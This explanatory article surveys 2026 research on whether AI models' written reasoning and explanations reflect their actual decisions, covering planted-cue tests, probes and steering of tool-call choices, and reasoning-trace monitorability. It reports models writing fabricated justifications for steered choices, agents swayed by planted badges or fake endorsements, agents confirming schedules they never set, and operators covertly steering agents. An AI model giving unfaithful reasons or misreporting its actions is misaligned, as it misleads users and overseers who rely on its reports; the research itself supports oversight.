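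Another defence of written reasoning is that a hint such as "the answer is C" needs no working out, so a model can use it without writing anything down. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares such hints with ones that reveal the answer only after a calculation (0 for A, 1 for B and so on). Its results across eleven models support an earlier finding that reasoning traces remain useful for monitoring when a model has to compute something to use the hint. That is reassuring for anyone watching for complicated schemes, but it helps less with scheduling and selection, where the hidden influence may be as simple as a position in a list or a "recommended" badge.

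### Explanations that help people predict

An explanation that omits a cue can still help someone predict what the model will do next. The strongest evidence for this comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

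gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The real gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

To test whether any plausible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues also swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations always helped more, but only slightly. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Across the five model families, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain from a model's own. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could have supplied, and only the remainder is evidence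 that the models know something particular about their own decisions.

The explanations also misled all five predictors in 6% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also made human participants more accurate and more confident in predicting model behavior. The size of the measured effect depended on how the researchers altered the cases and who made the predictions.

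These results are compatible with the planted-cue experiments because the two tests change different things. An owner who reads "I chose 02:45 because electricity is cheap then" could predict the agent's choice on most nights, when only the prices change, but not on a night when someone has reordered the list. Mayne and colleagues drew most of their cases from real data about patients, employees and bank customers, with no misleading hints. They acknowledge that their results are averages and may not be reassuring enough where a single failure would be serious.

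### Reasons that the evidence supports

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for a weaker property. The paper tests agents that choose something for a client, such as an investment, while reading material designed to mislead the agents, such as fabricated endorsements. Each agent gives its choice and a list of reasons with citations. A language model then scores from 0 to 100 how well the legitimate evidence supports each reason, and the faithfulness score is the average.

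An agent can raise this average by giving fewer reasons. Three reasons that score 100, 100 and 40 average 80, and dropping the weakest brings the average to 100. Huang and colleagues trained small models to resist manipulation and found that part of the improvement came from giving fewer reasons, though the models also became better at selecting evidence. After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.6% for support, but 28.7% of its decisions were still wrong.

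The scoring model can also make mistakes. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) had a model check whether evidence supported an answer, and planted errors in the accompanying rationale. People reviewed ten flawed rationales that the model had accepted, and rejected nine or marked them unclear.

Even a perfect check of the evidence can't show why the agent decided. Suppose an agent chooses between two electricity tariffs for an owner who will move house in three months. Tariff A has no exit fee, and tariff B has a lower unit price but a large exit fee. The comparison website puts a "most popular" badge on one of them. In this invented case, the agent simply follows the badge:

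| | Badge on A | Badge on B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | A | B |
| Stated reason | "A has no exit fee" | "B has the lower unit price" |
| Support from the tariff sheets | 100% | 100% |
| What settled the choice | The badge | The badge |

Huang and colleagues recognise that their support score judges each reason separately and doesn't test whether the reasons together justify the choice. They therefore score the decision as well, and combine the two into a reward:

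reward = −1 + 1.5 × decision + 0.5 × support

The decision counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Tariff A is right for this owner. With the badge on B, the agent gets −1 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the benchmark detects the bad choice. With the badge on A, the agent gets −1 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 1, the highest possible reward, even though its choice did not depend on the exit fee. Experimenters would have to move the badge and run the decision again to discover this.

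## Tool-use decisions that can be detected before the model reasons

Researchers can plant cues in a model's input and check whether its decision changes. If they have access to the model's internals, they can instead look there for the decision before the model writes anything. In April 2026, a team tried this with two small, openly available reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to find out whether the models decide about tool use before or during their written reasoning. Each model received a request and a list of tools, and had to decide whether to call one.

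### Reading a decision with a probe

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each position. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns those numbers into a prediction:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Each h is an activation, and each w is a weight that the probe learns from past cases. The function σ converts the total into a probability. Apart from that last step, the formula is the same as the simple loan score, with activations in place of facts about the applicant.

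Real models have thousands of activations at each position, but suppose there are only three, with values 0.5, 2 and −1. If the probe's weights are 2, 1 and −1, and b = −1, the total is 1 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 3. Since σ(3) ≈ 0.95, the probe predicts a tool call with 95% probability.

Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model called a tool than to a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.90 means that the probe ranks 90% of such pairs correctly, which isn't the same as predicting 90% of decisions correctly.

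The April team tested two models on two sets of tool-calling problems, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In all four settings, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 before the model had written any reasoning. Probe readings taken before and after the reasoning agreed in over 80% of cases. The probes did worse about 5% to 10% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered. Either the models briefly reconsidered, or the decision was harder to read at those positions.

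### Pushing the decision the other way

A probe can show that activations predict a decision, but not that they affect it. To test that, researchers use steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + α × d

Here d is a list of numbers as long as h, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. A common choice for d is the average activation before tool calls minus the average before other responses.

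If d is the probe's own weights and α is −1, the activations in the example become −1.5, 1 and 0, the total falls to −3, and the probe predicts a call with only 5% probability. The arithmetic guarantees this drop, so the important question is whether the model also acts differently.

The team steered 100 new cases in each direction in each setting. These are the numbers of decisions that flipped:

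| Model and problems | Pushed away from a call | Pushed towards a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 45 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Steering along an unrelated direction flipped none, so disturbing the model didn't simply cause the flips by itself. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the team used a steering strength of 30 there and 12 everywhere else.

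In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark". Without steering, the model called no tool. When the team steered it towards a tool call, it set the volume instead of playing the song, and wrote a justification that didn't mention the steering. Asking the model about the steering probably wouldn't have helped either, since the models in Ferrara's experiment couldn't tell whether anyone had altered their activations.

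Steering can also stop a model from making a sensible tool call. In one case, a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the model had a tool that searches for salons by city. Without steering, it called the tool after five sentences of reasoning. With steering, it wrote almost three times as much, cited the "New York, NY" example in the tool's description, treated the missing state as a problem, and asked the user for more details. It didn't need those details, but the request would have seemed polite and reasonable to the user.

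The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 compare the steered reasoning with the original. When steering pushed Qwen3-4B into making a tool call on When2Call, the two judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the 62 flips. In 53 of those, they found the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call.

These results show that a model can write a fluent justification for a choice that steering imposed on it. They don't show how often this happens without steering, which may put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Steering may also affect more than an early decision. In a similar experiment, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steered five small models on yes-or-no questions. One model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to reach the answer it was steered toward. But they steered the models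 at every position after the question, including where the model wrote its answer, so some of the effect may have been on the answer directly. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

### Why a predictable decision may still be open

Some decisions are predictable from the request alone. If a user asks for tomorrow's weather and the available tools include a weather tool, anyone could predict the call without looking inside the model. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which tool a model picks. They found that a separate program given only the request could identify the right tool about as well as it could be identified from the model's activations.

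Shuffling the list of tools sometimes changed the model's choice even though the request stayed the same. A program that read only the request therefore couldn't tell which choice belonged to which order. For Gemma 3 4B, the activations matched the choice made under the same order 172 times and the choice made under the other order 75 times. The corresponding counts were 76 and 76 for Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 for Llama 3.1 8B. Only Gemma's activations clearly revealed the model's own choice, as opposed to what the request was about.

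A model can also abandon an answer that a probe predicted correctly. On questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before any reasoning, with AUROCs of about 0.99 or higher. Yet when the experimenters replaced the reasoning with a version that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The models didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but it could still change them, so a predictable answer doesn't prove that the written reasoning has no effect.

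*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a probe may find an answer early in the reasoning, before the model would give that answer if stopped and asked. In the paper's tests, the answer the model would have given changed considerably during the reasoning and usually settled on the right one only near the end.

Probes can also pick up the words a model is about to write instead of its decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B reason through puzzles with several possible answers. Just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. Another probe, reading the same activations, identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In Qwen3-8B, however, on general knowledge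 questions and with a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate.

This matters most for readings taken at the end of the reasoning, just before the tool call. It is less of a problem for the April team's early readings, because the next words were the start of the reasoning, not the call.

### A decision that forms during the text

*Why2Speak* provides the clearest evidence against a general claim that models decide first and reason afterwards. Its experimenters had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to say something or stay silent. One version reasoned before deciding. They trained another to give its decision at once. Probes then tried to read the decision at different points:

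| Version and position | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reasoning version, before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Reasoning version, 25% to 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Reasoning version, at the end | 0.976 |
| Direct version, before its answer | 0.997 |

A classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.631 for the reasoning version, so the activations initially revealed little more than the text did. The decision could be read from the activations only towards the end in the reasoning version, but from the start in the direct version.

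The evidence comes from only one set of artificial conversations. The probes did find a modest early signal when the model read whole conversations instead of three-line extracts. The final probe score may partly reflect the reasoning the model had just written. A low early score doesn't prove that the model hadn't decided, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

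The difference between the two experiments may come from the tasks. A request often makes it obvious whether a tool is needed, while deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes more reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between tasks when they tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On questions that mainly required recall, probes could identify the answer long before a second model could infer it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model became able to identify DeepSeek-R1's answer at about the same rate. The contrast between the two kinds of questions was weaker for GPT-OSS.

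If scheduling works the same way, an agent may make an easy choice, such as picking the only cheap hour of the night, before it writes anything. It is more likely to need written arithmetic when it has to schedule a car's charging around a deadline, a power limit and three appliances. Nobody has yet run these probes on a household agent.

In *Why2Speak*, making the decision depend on the text also led the model to miss more moments when it should have spoken. The reasoning version stayed silent in 57.9% of those moments, compared with 7.9% for the direct version. A developer who picks the direct version because it is more accurate gets no reasoning to inspect.

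### What a tool call depends on

"I used the calculator because I needed it" is often a false explanation for a tool call. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, first without a calculator and then with one available. It counted the calculator as necessary if a model got a problem wrong at least once in ten tries without it. Qwen3-8B used the calculator 1,964 times, and in 78% of those cases it had solved the problem correctly all ten times without it. Llama-3.2-3B did not use the calculator in 75% of the cases where it was necessary.

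Probes could often detect both the need for a tool and the decision to call one. In the later layers, just before the model responded, the two signals pointed in almost unrelated directions. A model can therefore have accurate information about whether it needs a tool and still base its decision on something else.

Written reasoning doesn't reliably close that gap. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a tool was needed from the activations of six models, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, better than the models' own written assessments. When they told Llama-3.3-70B to reason about the need first, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described its intention to call a tool without issuing a valid call. The household agents that confirmed schedules they had never set failed in much the same way.

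As a remedy, Sun and colleagues had software read the probe and begin the model's response, for example with "I need to use a tool for this question". This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. With this method, the transcript also contains a sentence that looks like the model's own reason but came from a separate program.

Whether a model calls a tool can depend on wording that users may not suspect matters. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of coding requests in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", switched Qwen3-8B from a tool call to an ordinary reply. They found a single direction in the model's activations that controlled the switch. Adding it produced a call for every "discuss"-type request they tested, and removing it stopped every call for the "write"-type requests.

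Much of the tendency to call tools came from the part of the prompt that shows the model how to format a tool call. For a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 85% with the full prompt and almost zero without the formatting instructions. Verbs like "discuss" in the request suppressed this tendency. A faithful reason for some calls would therefore be "my instructions show me how to call tools, and nothing in your request discouraged it", which few people would find convincing.

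Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which the verb made a difference, which partly accounts for the perfect scores. The same direction had a weaker effect in long customer-service conversations, where adding it produced tool calls in 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text, and removing it stopped 36.7% of calls. They ran the main study with the model's reasoning switched off, so it shows what can determine a call when the model writes nothing beforehand, but not how much reasoning would change the decision.

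The direction behind a tool call is sometimes related to whether the model needs the tool. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), one direction in Qwen3-4B's internal representations controlled how often the model used a search engine, a calculator and Python. When the experimenters strengthened it, the model made the extra searches mainly for questions about obscure subjects that it couldn't answer alone.

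### What the order of the text tells a user

An agent's written reasoning doesn't show when the agent made its decision. The reasoning might compare eight prices and end with "so the dishwasher will start at 02:45". The agent may have settled on 02:45 before writing the first price, or only as it wrote the last one, and the text would look the same. An owner would naturally assume that the comparison came before the choice.

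A stated reason can be faithful even if the model made its decision before writing out any reasoning. The network may have compared the prices while processing the input, in which case "electricity is cheapest then" is faithful even if the written comparison came too late to affect the choice. But the agent can't support a claim about its own deliberation, such as "after weighing all the options, I chose 02:45". The rationale should give the price as the reason without describing how the agent reached its decision.

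A well-argued trace also doesn't show that nobody interfered. Wu and colleagues warn that an operator with access to a model's activations could redirect its tool calls without any sign of it in the response. For example, an energy supplier could steer its customers' agents towards its own tariff, and the agents might still give sensible reasons for choosing it. Customers would be more likely to notice if they gave the same request and tariffs to an agent the supplier didn't run.
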